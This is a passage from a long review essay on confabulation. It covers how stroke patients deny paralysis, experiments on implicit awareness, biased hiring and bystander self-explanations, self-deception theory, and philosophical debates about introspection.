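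In a third type of account, denial requires two separate faults. The first, such as a loss of feeling or a broken comparator, makes it seem to the patient that the arm works. The second prevents the patient from rejecting this idea when the evidence contradicts it. Hirstein's theory of confabulation has the same structure.

Phantom limbs are a good argument for the second fault. Some people who have lost a limb vividly feel it move but know that nothing is moving, so a convincing feeling of movement is not enough to produce anosognosia. Langer and Bogousslavsky also cite an experiment in which people had to identify a word from a series of clues. Patients with anosognosia stuck to wrong answers even when new clues contradicted them, so their difficulty in revising beliefs was not limited to beliefs about the arm. The two-fault account is still incomplete because it does not explain why these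 patients cannot reject a bad idea.

These theories may each be right about different patients. Both 2025 reviews conclude that anosognosia has several interacting causes.

### A healthy hand that responds to a paralysed one

When people draw a straight line with one hand and a circle with the other, the line tends to bulge into an oval. Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues (2012) used this effect in *'Moving' a paralysed hand* to test whether patients who said they were moving a paralysed hand were really trying to move it.

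Blindfolded participants drew vertical lines with the right hand on a tablet for 12 seconds at a time. In some trials, they used only that hand. In others, the researchers asked them to draw circles with the left hand as well, or just to imagine doing so. The researchers measured how far the right hand strayed from a vertical line.

| Group | Could the left hand move? | Did the lines become more oval when the left hand was supposed to draw circles? |
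|---|---|---|
| 10 healthy people | Yes | Yes |
| 3 patients with anosognosia | No | Yes |
| 5 patients who knew they were paralysed | No | No |
| 2 patients with motor neglect, who rarely use a hand that still works | Yes | No |

The effect was clear in each of the three patients with anosognosia and about as large as in healthy people. On a scale from 0 to 4, these patients rated their left hand's drawing 3, 4 and 4, while the examiner gave each a 0. Imagining the circles had no significant effect on the lines in any group, so the patients seem to have planned a real movement, although Beccherle and colleagues describe the result as an effect of imagined movement.

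The curved lines are better evidence of sincerity than anything a patient could say. To fake the effect, a blindfolded patient would have had to know about it, bend the lines by a realistic amount, and do so only when asked to move both hands. The lines are direct evidence only that the patients planned to move the left hand, since a person can try to move without believing that they have succeeded. The patients' ratings are the evidence that they believed they had moved it, and the drawings make those ratings much more credible.

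The study included only three patients with anosognosia. The comparison with patients who knew they were paralysed is also hard to interpret, because those patients had been paralysed for 25 to 60 days and, as Garbarini and colleagues acknowledge, may have stopped trying to move the hand. The difference between the groups may therefore reflect whether patients tried to move, which would usually depend on what they believed but could also depend on habit.

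All three patients with anosognosia also approached everyday two-handed tasks as though both hands worked. Nothing they said or did suggested that they had registered the paralysis, though some other patients do show signs of registering it.

### Patients who act as if they know

Some patients deny that they are paralysed but never try to get out of their chair without help, which may be a sign of implicit awareness. But a patient might also stay in the chair because a nurse told them to, so researchers have designed more specific tests.

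Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues (2010), in *Explicit and implicit anosognosia or upper limb motor impairment*, tested 30 patients with right-hemisphere damage. The patients rated their own abilities on a questionnaire and then performed tasks that are easier with two hands but possible with one. Someone who believes both hands work should start as if to use both. Patients with anosognosia tended to do this, but some patients showed awareness on one measure and not the other. Feedback also seemed to affect the two kinds of awareness differently. A patient who starts with one hand may be aware of the paralysis at some level, but could also have picked up the habit from weeks of failed attempts without realising why it worked better.

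Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2011), in *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness*, compared what patients said with what they did in a single task. They asked 12 patients with anosognosia to pick up large objects, such as a tray with six glasses, and hold them level. All 12 said they would use both hands. A person using both hands would put the right hand near the right end of the tray, but someone using only the right hand would have to hold it near the middle.

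Five patients moved their right hand towards the middle, by an average of at least a quarter of the object's length. Two always grasped the far right end. The other five moved towards the middle only for the longest objects, an umbrella and a stick, perhaps because these drew their attention further to the left. One of these five showed the reverse pattern of awareness. He had acknowledged his paralysis almost completely in an interview, but in this task he said he could use both hands and usually reached for the far right.

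Many stroke patients pay too little attention to their left side, which could also make them grasp objects by the right end. Moro and colleagues tested five patients who had this inattention but knew they were paralysed. All five held the objects near the middle, so inattention does not seem to explain why the others reached for the far right.

The evidence for implicit awareness in the five patients is less clear. On average, they each gripped the objects between 25% and 40% of the way along, and one only just passed the researchers' 25% cut-off. The patients who knew they were paralysed averaged between 43% and 50%. The five may have had only a weak or intermittent sense that the left hand would not help.

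In a second task, the same 12 patients attempted two-handed actions such as tying a knot and dealing cards. Three became noticeably more aware of their paralysis just before or during the attempt. None of these three was among the five who had adjusted their grip. Patients who did better on one task tended to do worse on the other, which suggests that adjusting to a paralysis and recognising it in words depend on different processes. This pattern comes from only 12 patients and needs confirmation.

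Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, looked for a reaction that patients would find hard to control. They asked 14 paralysed patients, seven of whom had anosognosia, to complete unfinished sentences without using the first word that came to mind. Compared with the patients who knew they were paralysed, those with anosognosia were slower on sentences about disability than on sentences about other unpleasant subjects. But they denied that the sentences about disability applied to them. Six of the seven showed both the slowing and the denial.

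The delay suggests that disability had special significance for these patients, but it doesn't show what they had registered about themselves. For days or weeks, doctors and relatives had probably been telling them that they were paralysed. A patient who sincerely thought everyone was wrong might also react strongly to the subject. In a statement from King's College London (2010), Fotopoulou proposed that brain damage prevents patients from combining memories and the emotions associated with them into a stable awareness of themselves.

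In the Errand Choice Test, patients judge which of two everyday tasks would be easier, such as combing their hair or folding a sheet of paper. Cocchini, Beschin and Della Sala (2017), in *Unawareness for Motor Impairment and Distorted Perception of Task Difficulty*, gave this test and a questionnaire about motor abilities to 73 patients with damage to one side of the brain. The two measures gave different results for 27% of the patients. About 21% seemed unaware of their impairment only on the questionnaire, and 6% only on the errand test.

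This does not mean that 27% of patients secretly knew about a paralysis they denied, since the sample included patients without anosognosia. Both tests also asked for judgments, so neither directly compared words with actions. And two imperfect tests will classify some borderline patients differently even if they measure the same thing. Patients with anosognosia chose much as healthy volunteers did when the volunteers imagined using both hands. One would expect this if the patients thought both hands worked, so it also supports their sincerity.

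A larger, more recent study supports the distinction between the two kinds of awareness. Beccherle and colleagues describe a 40-item assessment, published in 2021, that an international group gave to 131 patients with right-hemisphere strokes. A statistical analysis of the answers separated explicit and implicit awareness into different factors. Patients can therefore probably have one kind without the other, as the small experiments suggested, though those experiments cannot show how often this happens.

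### Rewards, cold water and a false injection

To test whether patients secretly know that they are paralysed, the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran offered them a choice between a one-handed task and a two-handed task, with a reward for success. A patient who knew about the paralysis could still deny it and choose the one-handed task to get the reward. *Anosognosia in parietal lobe syndrome* (Ramachandran, 1995) reports that patients chose the two-handed task on 17 of 18 trials. They failed repeatedly, but did not become frustrated or learn to choose the other task.

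The patients gave up a reward they could have had, which is good evidence that they were sincere. Ramachandran drew the stronger conclusion that they had no "tacit knowledge" of the paralysis at all. But their choices show only that any such knowledge did not guide the decision, and eighteen trials are too few to rule out implicit awareness in patients generally.

Another of Ramachandran's tests suggests that patients can have information about their paralysis even while they deny it. He put cold water into the left ear of BM, a patient who had denied her paralysis. This stimulates the balance system and was known to relieve some effects of right-hemisphere damage. BM then recalled the paralysis, which Ramachandran describes as a "repressed" memory surfacing. If she was remembering it, her brain must have recorded it while she was denying it.

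Other researchers have also seen anosognosia disappear briefly after this treatment. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou explain how the comparator theory could account for this. Cold water may briefly but strongly activate the damaged monitoring system, so that the patient notices the paralysis. On this account, BM could have discovered that her arm was paralysed and worked out that it had been paralysed before. An experimenter could test this by asking about particular failures during the period of denial. If the patient remembered details she could not have worked out, this would be much stronger evidence of a stored memory.

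In 1996, Ramachandran and Rogers-Ramachandran gave a patient a harmless reason for his paralysis. They injected salt water into his paralysed left arm but told him it was an anaesthetic that would paralyse the arm for a few minutes. He then reported that the arm "seemed to want to do nothing". When they repeated the procedure on his healthy right arm, he did not say it was paralysed, so suggestion alone cannot explain his answer about the left arm.

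One interpretation is that he wanted to avoid the truth and could admit the paralysis once it seemed temporary. Another is that the false injection led him to expect no movement, so he stopped relying on his brain's usual prediction that the arm would move and noticed that it didn't. Both interpretations fit the result, which came from a single patient.

In a 2004 study by Marcel and colleagues, some patients overestimated how well they could perform two-handed tasks, but gave realistic answers when the examiner asked, "If I were in your present state, how well would I be able to…?" These patients understood what the paralysis would prevent someone from doing, but did not apply this to themselves. Four patients in the study by Moro and colleagues also overestimated their own abilities, but correctly judged those of another paralysed patient sitting in front of them.

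### From stored information to knowledge and intent

It is tempting to say that a patient who grips a tray near the middle "really knows" about the paralysis, and so must be lying when she denies it. To reach that conclusion, an investigator would have to establish four things:

1. Her brain has registered the paralysis.
2. She could put this information into words when she denied being paralysed.
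3. She believed at that moment that she was paralysed.
4. She denied it so that someone else would believe her arm worked.

The grip and the slow responses to sentences support only the first claim, because information can affect a hand movement or delay an answer without the person being able to report it. The false injection and the question about the examiner come closer to supporting the second, because both led patients to say something realistic. But they did so by changing the patients' expectations or point of view, so they don't show that the patients could have given the same answer to the original question. None of these experiments supports the third or fourth claim, or suggests that the patients were deliberately withholding the information.

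Langer and Bogousslavsky ask whether a patient really believes her denial or what her behaviour reflects. They suggest that she may consciously believe her denial and believe the opposite at a less conscious level. But the tray experiment does not require two beliefs, because the patient's brain may have learned that a grip near the middle stops the tray from tipping without representing that her left arm is paralysed.

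A patient's sincerity also does not prove that her brain lacks the information. BM gave every sign of not knowing about her paralysis, but she may have had a memory of it. With the split-brain patient P.S., the surgery explained why the speaking half of his brain lacked the true reason. In anosognosia, the information is not cleanly separated from speech in this way, so an investigator cannot tell from a denial alone whether the patient's brain never registered the paralysis or registered it but failed to use it.

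None of these studies reports the kind of evidence that would indicate deliberate deception, such as a patient denying the paralysis to her doctor but privately asking her husband to cut up her food because her arm no longer works. In the choice-blindness experiments, people who noticed a swap but didn't mention it could say so afterwards. Many patients recover their awareness within weeks, so researchers could similarly ask them what they had known while they were denying the paralysis, although they might have trouble separating that from what they had since learned.

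## Self-serving reasons given for biased choices

People sometimes have a stake in their own explanations. The shoppers who picked the right-most stockings had little to lose by admitting that position had swayed them. A manager who turns down a woman for a job because she is a woman has much more to lose by admitting it, to other people and to himself. If he says he chose a male candidate for his experience, he may well believe it. He is then sincere but not disinterested, because the explanation protects his reputation and self-respect.

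Little evidence supported the idea that stroke patients deny their paralysis mainly to protect themselves. Experiments on prejudice can test for a protective motive more directly, because researchers can give people an excuse or take it away and see whether their behaviour changes.

### A film as an excuse

In a 1979 experiment, Melvin Snyder and colleagues asked people to choose between two places to watch a film. Someone was already sitting in each place, and one of the two appeared to be physically disabled. When the same film was showing in both places, a participant who avoided the disabled person had no obvious excuse. When the films were different, the participant could put the choice down to the film. People avoided the disabled person only when the films were different.

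Any one participant could have given a believable reason, such as "I wanted to see the comedy", and for some it would have been true. But taste in films cannot explain the overall pattern if each film plays beside the disabled person equally often. Suppose that 70% of people prefer a comedy to a western, and that they choose only by film. Then 70% should sit beside the disabled person when the comedy plays there, and 30% when the western does. The average is 50% whatever the films are. If far fewer than half sit there, something other than the film is keeping people away.

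The experiment is much better evidence that people avoided the disabled person than that they believed the reasons they gave. Snyder and colleagues expected people to want to avoid the disabled person without revealing it. Someone could have knowingly used the film as an excuse, or felt a slight unease, noticed the other film, and sincerely concluded that they wanted to see it. Either way, they would have ended up in the same seat. One way to tell these cases apart would be to let people choose when they were sure that nobody would ever find out. A person who wants only to hide the motive from others would no longer need the excuse, but a person who is also hiding it from themselves still would.

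### Qualifications that gain and lose importance

Hiring decisions often provide excuses of this kind because candidates usually have different strengths. Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, presented six studies of how people justify biased decisions about job and college applicants. "Casuistry" means reasoning that sounds principled but is bent to suit a particular case. In one study, men chose between a man and a woman for a job with a construction company. One candidate had more education and the other more experience, and the researchers varied which was which.

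| Version | The man's advantage | The woman's advantage | A respectable reason for choosing the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Education | Experience | "Education matters more in this job." |
| B | Experience | Education | "Experience matters more in this job." |

Participants treated education as less important when the woman had more of it. Either reason in the table is sensible, and there is no agreed way to weigh a degree against several years of work. An employer who read a single participant's explanation would therefore find nothing wrong with it. The bias is visible only when someone compares the two versions, because the principle changes with the sex of the more educated candidate.

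Norton and colleagues studied both race and gender, and included people who favoured another group as well as people who favoured their own. In each case, participants inflated the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. People can therefore shift the criteria whether they want to help a disadvantaged applicant or keep that applicant out.

In 2005, Uhlmann and Cohen tested whether bias changes how people see an applicant or which criteria they use. Participants evaluated a man or a woman applying to be police chief. Some applicants were streetwise, with experience of tough neighbourhoods, while others had more formal education. Participants rated how strong the applicant was in each respect and how much each quality mattered in a police chief. They saw the same strengths in the man and the woman, but rated a quality as more important when the man had it. When the job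 was a professorship in women's studies, participants adjusted the criteria in favour of the woman.

In another of their experiments, some participants had to commit to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's sex, and this eliminated the discrimination. The result suggests that shifting the criteria was part of how participants reached a biased decision, not just a way to defend it afterwards.

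This complicates the claim that their explanations were false. Suppose a manager feels more comfortable with the male candidate, and this leads him to give experience a lot of weight. When he says "I chose him for his experience", he accurately describes a step in his reasoning. But he leaves out why he gave experience so much weight and, like the shoppers who cited the knit, he is wrong about what made the difference.

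As with the stockings, the comparison can reveal bias in a group but not in an individual. To detect it in one manager, a researcher would need to see him make many decisions with the qualifications switched around. An employer with years of hiring records might be able to do this, but a laboratory participant who saw the same two CVs with the names swapped would quickly guess the purpose.

### Bystanders who denied that other people mattered

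Failing to help someone in danger is harder to admit than preferring one candidate. In the 1960s, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people become less likely to help as the number of other witnesses grows. In their best-known experiment, students heard someone over an intercom who seemed to be having an epileptic seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four other people were listening.

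Nisbett and Wilson (1977) recount that Latané and Darley asked participants in their experiments whether the presence of other people had influenced them. They asked "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly", and participants always said it had not. The participants knew that other people were there but did not consider this relevant.

They also had a motive to deny it, because saying "I left it to the others" would mean admitting that they had put a stranger's life at risk for a poor reason.

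Latané and Darley also described their experiments to people who had not taken part. These people predicted that the presence of others would not affect what anyone did, including themselves. Like Nisbett and Wilson's observers, they had no behaviour of their own to excuse. Most people therefore probably did not know about the effect, and a bystander could deny it in good faith.

These findings cannot show how much self-protection contributed to the denials. Researchers could estimate this by studying hidden influences that make people behave better, such as a pleasant smell that makes them more generous. If people overlook these influences just as often, ignorance is enough to explain the denials. If they readily admit to influences that are less embarrassing but equally hard to notice, self-protection probably plays a part.

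### Telling a deliberate excuse from a sincere one

According to the theory of *aversive racism*, many White people sincerely support racial equality but also have negative feelings about Black people that they are unaware of. They treat people equally when discrimination would be obvious, and discriminate when they can find a reason other than race for the decision. But a person who knows he is prejudiced and wants to hide it would also discriminate only when he had a good excuse, so this pattern of choices cannot show whether someone is unaware of his prejudice or hiding it.

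Uhlmann and Cohen's experiment on commitment also can't distinguish deliberate discrimination from bias that people are unaware of. Someone who has already said that education matters most can't easily say otherwise to justify a biased choice, whether or not they know they are biased. Uhlmann and Cohen also found that participants who considered themselves more objective tended to show more bias. This fits the idea that biased people believe their own reasons, but people hiding a bias they knew about would also say that they had been objective.

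Norton and colleagues conclude that casuistry lets people appear unbiased "to both others and themselves". The shifting criteria are good evidence that people appear unbiased to others, since anyone who read a single justification would find it respectable. Showing that they also appear unbiased to themselves requires evidence of what participants believed, because a participant who knew he wanted a man for the construction job could have written the same justification.

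Better evidence of sincerity comes from a 1973 experiment on changes of opinion. Goethals and Reckman surveyed high-school students about 30 social issues, including whether to bus children between districts to integrate schools. A week or two later, they brought together groups of three students who agreed about busing. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, argued persistently for the opposite view. Most of the students who had supported busing came to oppose it. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original answers, reminding them that the researchers still had the surveys and would check. On average, the converted students wrongly recalled that they had opposed busing from the start. Students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered their answers accurately.

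None of the students said that the discussion had changed their mind. Admitting that a classmate has just talked you out of your opinion can be embarrassing, so they had some interest in believing that they had been consistent. But anyone who deliberately misreported an opinion could expect the researchers to catch them, so the students' mistakes are much more likely to have been sincere.

Harold Kelley suggested a different kind of argument in 1967. In many experiments of that period, researchers used mild social pressure to make people do something unpleasant, and the people's attitudes then shifted to fit what they had done. Philip Zimbardo and colleagues, for example, persuaded people to eat a grasshopper. When asked why he had agreed, one participant replied, "it was just no big deal". Kelley pointed out that people who realised the experimenter's pressure was responsible would have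 no need to change their attitudes, so the change is evidence that they had not recognised the pressure. This argument doesn't rely on what people say, but it assumes that Kelley was right about what causes the change.

Researchers could adapt Goethals and Reckman's warning by offering money for accuracy. After a manager explains that he chose the man for his experience, they could pay him if he correctly predicts whom similar managers chose when the woman had more experience. He should bet that most of them chose the woman if he believes his own explanation, and the man if he knows that sex decided his choice. The test would not be conclusive, because he could think that other managers are biased and that he is not.

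None of the experiments on seating or hiring used a test like this. Their participants probably included some who knew exactly what they were doing, some who had no idea, and some who had a suspicion they preferred not to examine.

### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that evolution might favour a tendency to believe convenient falsehoods, because self-deception hides the signs that give a liar away. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) developed this idea into a full theory in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*. People who know they are lying may give themselves away through nervousness or excessive caution, and listeners have good reason to learn these signs. Believing the falsehood removes the signs because the speaker is no longer hiding anything.

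Von Hippel and Trivers propose two further advantages of self-deception. It spares people the mental effort of lying, which requires keeping track of both the truth and the story. And if the falsehood is discovered, people usually punish an honest mistake less severely than a lie. Von Hippel and Trivers also argue that people who overrate themselves can show more confidence than they have earned, which brings social benefits.

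Any theory of self-deception has to explain how one person can be both the deceiver and the deceived. According to one theory, this is possible because the mind's processes are partly separate. Someone's conscious attitude can differ from an unconscious one, and an automatic reaction can differ from a considered judgment. For example, a manager might consciously believe that men and women are equally suited to a job but react more warmly to men. If he then chooses a man and sincerely cites experience as the reason, the theory predicts that he will mislead his colleagues more effectively than if he had lied, without intending to mislead them.

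Egan (2011) objects that self-deception may benefit the individual enough to have evolved even without any effect on other people. For example, a person who overestimates her chances might keep trying when a realist would give up. If so, her confidence may persuade other people only as a side effect.

Another commentator on the theory doubts that false beliefs are a good way to provide motivation. If a project is worth attempting at a 30% chance of success, a person can attempt it without believing that the chance is 70%. This objection weakens Egan's alternative more than the original theory, because a speaker who wants to persuade others may gain from the false belief itself. The commentator also argues that self-deception requires two representations in one mind, one accurate and one inaccurate. By that standard, a manager who is merely wrong about his reasons has not deceived himself.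 The hiring experiments did not show that participants had an accurate representation of their real reasons.

The most serious problem in 2011 was a lack of direct evidence, because most of the studies von Hippel and Trivers relied on showed that people held flattering or convenient beliefs but did not test whether those beliefs helped them deceive anyone. Later research has partly filled this gap. In 2017, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel reported that people who had to persuade others about a stranger's character gathered information in a way that suited their task, came to believe the one-sided picture, and were more persuasive as a result.

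In a study published in 2022, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele found a similar effect at international debating competitions, where teams are randomly assigned a side to argue. Even before the debate began, debaters leaned towards their assigned side, including on factual questions for which the researchers rewarded accurate answers. Because the sides were random, the assignment must have changed the debaters' beliefs. These beliefs were probably sincere, since honest answers paid better.

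These results make it plausible that the need to persuade can produce a sincere belief. They don't show that evolution shaped self-deception for this purpose, since people might instead learn that conviction is persuasive. They also don't establish why a particular manager believes his explanation. A reason may occur to him because it is flattering, or just because people usually mention work experience when they explain a hiring decision.

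### Whether a sincere speaker is innocent

"Innocent" can mean that a person did not try to deceive anyone, or that they are not to blame. A manager who turns down a woman out of bias, but sincerely believes he had another reason, is innocent in the first sense, and it would be unfair to treat him as a liar. But she still did not get the job, and his sincerity may make the injustice harder to detect, because his colleagues will find him convincing.

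Whether he is to blame depends largely on what he could reasonably have done. If he was unaware that the candidate's sex influenced him, he could not have found this out just by thinking harder about his reasons, and it would be harsh to blame him for that. He could, however, have written down his criteria before he saw the applications, or asked a colleague to remove the names. These precautions take little effort, and a person with power over other people's careers has more reason to take them than a shopper choosing stockings.

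His responsibility also grows as he learns more. Suppose a colleague shows him that over ten years he has praised whichever qualification, experience or education, a man had more of. If he repeats that experience just happened to matter this time and refuses to look at the records, he may still sincerely believe it. But he is now keeping that belief by avoiding evidence, which brings him close to self-deception and makes his ignorance a much weaker excuse.

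A manager who hires a man and cites his experience is responsible for that explanation as well as for the hire. He could say "I think it was his experience, but I can't rule out that I was more comfortable with a man", which would claim no more than he knows. A convenient explanation can still be true, and the man may have been the better candidate. But because the explanation serves the manager's interests, his employer has reason to check it against his other decisions. The employer can do that, and correct an unfair decision, without first establishing whether the manager believed what he said.

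## How the human cases compare and what theories they support

Researchers know much more about what paralysed patients believed than about what biased employers believed. The five bodies of research also differ in how firmly they show that an explanation was false.

| Research | How investigators showed that the explanation was false | Was the true reason available to the speaker? | Best evidence of sincerity | Strongest rival reading |
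|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influences on judgment | They changed one detail between groups, or offered identical goods | Probably not | Outsiders with nothing to hide gave the same wrong answers | Shoppers correctly reported what they liked, or took "why" as a request for a justification |
| Choice blindness | They saw what each person chose, then handed over the other option | To some people, who had noticed the swap | Most people predicted they would notice a swap, and many were surprised to learn of one | People noticed and played along |
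| Split-brain patients | They gave the true cause to the right hemisphere | Probably not to the half of the brain that speaks | P.S. could not name what his right hemisphere had seen | He knew he was guessing |
| Denial of paralysis | They asked the patient to move the arm | Some patients had registered it, but perhaps not in a form they could report | Patients' good hands moved as if the paralysed hand were moving too | Patients know at some level and protect themselves from the truth |
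| Self-serving reasons | They found that people's criteria shifted to suit the candidate they preferred | Unknown, and probably different from person to person | Mostly indirect, from studies of opinion change and debating | People knew their motive and used a respectable excuse |

### Why a true reason may go unspoken

In *Confabulatory explanations*, Bortolotti points out that accurate information can be unavailable in different senses. Healthy people lack it because introspection, memory and self-interpretation are limited, while patients may have lost access to it through brain damage. It also matters whether the speaker's brain registered the true reason.

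In some cases, the brain probably did not record what influenced a person's choice. A shopper choosing stockings could see where each pair lay, but researchers detected the effect of position only by comparing many shoppers' choices. If her brain had not recorded that influence, she had no knowledge of it to withhold.

In other cases the brain registers the reason, but the information does not reach speech. P.S. is the clearest example, because he chose a shovel with his left hand to match a snow scene he could not name. A paralysed patient who grips a tray near the middle may be another, though her grip could also be a habit.

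Some people know the reason but don't say it. Ten people in Tübingen never reported a swapped photograph during the task but later said they had noticed. Someone who knowingly used a film as an excuse to avoid a disabled person would be another example, though unlike most of the Tübingen group, they would be hiding a motive.

Each situation needs a different method to bring out the truth. Paying for accuracy or interviewing in private may persuade someone to reveal a reason they are withholding, but neither would help a shopper who never had the information and would need to see the results for other shoppers. Some paralysed patients gave realistic answers when the question was changed to how the examiner would manage in their state. Small and Cook, who study how interviewers can establish people's motives, likewise separate deception from poor recall and from several biases, such as a bias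 towards reasonable-sounding motives. They warn that researchers who confuse these problems will probably fail to find the real motive.

A single choice-blindness experiment can include people in all three situations. This is a problem for any theory that treats choice blindness as one phenomenon, and a bigger problem for any theory that tries to unite all five bodies of research.

### Whether people interpret themselves as they interpret others

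Most people assume that they know their own beliefs, desires and intentions directly and have to work out everyone else's. The philosopher Peter Carruthers (2011) argues in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* that people use a single "mindreading" faculty to learn both. For example, a man who sees a friend glance at the door might conclude that she intends to leave. On this theory, he also learns of his own intention to leave by interpreting evidence, though he has more of it, including his inner speech and mental images.

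The theory predicts that misleading evidence will fool people about themselves much as it fools them about others. An onlooker who sees someone pick up a photograph and praise it will assume the person chose it. If the person holding the photograph relies on similar evidence, they may make the same mistake. The theory also fits Nisbett and Wilson's finding that outsiders gave the same wrong explanations as participants.

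*The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge* (Rimkevičius, 2020) reviews the evidence for six of the theory's predictions and finds that the theory has held up well. One prediction is that a condition that impairs people's understanding of others will also impair their self-knowledge. In a 2019 study by Carruthers and colleagues, autistic and non-autistic people who did better at reading other minds also did better at explicitly judging their own uncertainty. Brain research offers some further support. *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024), a doctoral thesis from Lund, reports that confabulation during choice blindness involves the brain network people use to understand others. But people explaining themselves to an experimenter may also be thinking about the experimenter, so activity in this network does not show that they learn their own attitudes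 by interpretation.

The evidence on decisions is weaker. Rimkevičius acknowledges that two experiments that Carruthers relied on heavily may be too flawed to support the conclusions. Better experiments show that people sometimes deny making decisions they did make. For evidence that people also claim decisions they did not make, Rimkevičius turns to choice blindness. The Tübingen results weaken this support, because some people who accepted the wrong photograph knew they had not chosen it.

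One patient is especially hard for the theory to explain. Both hands made inappropriate movements, but the patient denied intending the left hand's movements and claimed to have intended the right hand's. If the mindreading faculty was intact, it should not have failed for the left hand, and if it was damaged, its success with the right hand is puzzling. Rimkevičius concedes the difficulty but replies that theories of direct introspection face it too, and that one unusual patient cannot settle the matter.

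Anosognosia also fits poorly with Carruthers's theory that people use the same faculty to judge themselves and others. Some patients who overestimated their own abilities correctly judged those of another paralysed patient. Carruthers could reply that paralysis is not an attitude, and that a damaged comparator gives the faculty false evidence about the patient's own body, which is similar to how he explains some symptoms of schizophrenia. But the damaged comparator would then explain most of the error in anosognosia.

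### The case for direct access that sometimes fails

Andreotta (2020), in *Confabulation and Introspection*, accepts that people sometimes misreport their attitudes but denies that this undermines introspection. Carruthers's argument requires these mistakes to form the pattern expected if people were interpreting themselves, and Andreotta argues that this pattern does not exist. If so, the experiments are compatible with direct access that sometimes fails, just as optical illusions are compatible with people usually seeing what is there.

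Defenders of direct access need to say when it fails, or their view could accommodate any result. Louise Antony (2014) suggests an answer in a commentary on Newell and Shanks's paper. Many of the best-known experiments put people in situations where they had no reason for their decision, such as a choice between identical stockings. Their failure to report a reason accurately tells us little about people who did choose for a reason. If she is right, accuracy should be higher when people care about the options and can tell them apart. This fits the finding that children caught most swaps between familiar chocolate brands, but it does not explain the moral survey, in which people let almost a third of the reversals pass even when they had given the strongest possible answer.

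Fiala and Nichols (2009), in *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, object that people typically confabulate with low confidence, unlike when they introspect. If so, confabulation and introspection may be different processes. But low confidence is not a dependable sign of confabulation. In the card trick, raters judged explanations of swapped and unswapped choices to be equally certain, and in the 2021 brain-activity experiment, people could confabulate with high confidence.

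Morris and colleagues found that people described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all of those choices. This shows that people have private information about their choices, which both the direct-access theory and Carruthers's inferential theory accept. The researchers compare direct awareness to hearing a song in one's head, and inference to working out that the song is there because one has been humming it. But Carruthers also allows people to hear the song and use it as evidence. For example, a participant who had thought "too small" while looking at a house could draw on this inner speech, which no observer could hear.

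Much of the dispute is about what the stocking survey showed. Carruthers thinks shoppers claimed to have judged one pair superior when they had made no such judgment before choosing. Sandis, in *Verbal Reports and "Real" Reasons*, argues that people in experiments like these often correctly report the considerations they acted on, but don't know why those considerations influenced them. On Sandis's reading, a shopper who cited the knit was wrong about the cause of her attitude but not about the attitude itself. The survey doesn't show which reading is correct.

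### The pressure to answer "why"

Coltheart (2017), in *Confabulation and conversation*, starts with a doctor or experimenter asking someone "why". When the person has no true answer available, a normal human "drive for causal understanding" leads them to give an answer anyway. In patients, brain damage causes the strange experience, but explaining it may be normal. Stammers (2018), in *Confabulation, Explanation, and the Pursuit of Resonant Meaning*, quotes Coltheart's description of clinical confabulations as "cognitively normal responses to cognitively abnormal situations".

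Coltheart draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who proposed that people have a mental system for building maps of cause and effect. Finding an explanation feels satisfying, which encourages people to look for more. The system evolved because its maps are often accurate, but a wrong explanation can feel just as satisfying.

The theory predicts that healthy people will also confabulate if they cannot find the true cause of their behaviour. Hypnosis is a good test because the experimenter knows the cause. Stammers describes a person who received a hypnotic suggestion to raise an arm on hearing the word "money". When the person raised their arm and had to explain why, they said they had just felt like stretching. Like P.S., this person was unaware of the cause and gave an ordinary reason, but they had not had brain surgery.

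Spontaneous confabulation fits less well, because nobody has asked the patient anything. Stammers discusses Martha, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who believed she was entertaining guests at home when she was in a care home. Martha offered coffee, could not work the unfamiliar pot, and decided everyone had already had some. Stammers argues that Martha was responding to a puzzle she had noticed herself. This is plausible for the coffee pot, but it is less clear what puzzle led another patient to pack a suitcase to go and feed a baby who had long since grown up.

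People who lack information do not always confabulate when asked a question. Patients whose damage is confined to the rear parts of the memory system admit that they cannot remember, and some of Maier's participants said only that the solution had dawned on them. Coltheart's theory can explain why a patient blames arthritis when her paralysed arm does not move, but not why she rejects a doctor's correct explanation. That rejection probably requires a further fault in how she checks her beliefs.

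A general wish to find causes also does not explain why people so often choose flattering or sensible ones. Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, proposes that people feel obliged to know the reasons for their attitudes and want to have met this obligation. This would explain why shoppers mentioned the knit, which is a reason to buy stockings, and not the stockings' position, which is only a cause. Rimkevičius replies that people also misidentify mere causes, and that they often explain themselves in much the same way as they explain others, though they have no such obligation to explain others. The obligation may therefore influence which answer people give without being the only source of confabulation.

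### Explanations that people go on to live by

The theories so far treat a self-explanation as a report on the past. Strijbos and de Bruin (2015), in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping*, argue that it is also partly a commitment. A parent who says that time with her children matters more to her than promotion leads other people to expect her to act accordingly. If she keeps working late, her partner will eventually stop believing her, however sincere she is. To regain her authority on the subject, she may have to change her habits or surroundings as well as her thinking.

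Strijbos and de Bruin imagine a shopper who chose stockings entirely because of their position but says she chose them for their knit. From then on she buys only that knit and recommends it to her friends. They say that she was wrong about what caused her original judgment but has since made it true that she prefers the knit. They suggest that one could call her answer "self-constitution" rather than confabulation.

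This view predicts that giving a reason will affect later behaviour. Choice-blindness experiments support the prediction, since people who had explained a swapped choice were more likely to prefer the swapped face afterwards. The view gives another reason to check whether a manager who says that experience matters most keeps to that principle in later decisions.

However, later conduct cannot change the cause of an earlier choice. If the manager applies his principle fairly for the next ten years, his statement becomes a good description of how he hires, but he may still have rejected the first woman because of her sex. Strijbos and de Bruin do not claim that only the future matters.

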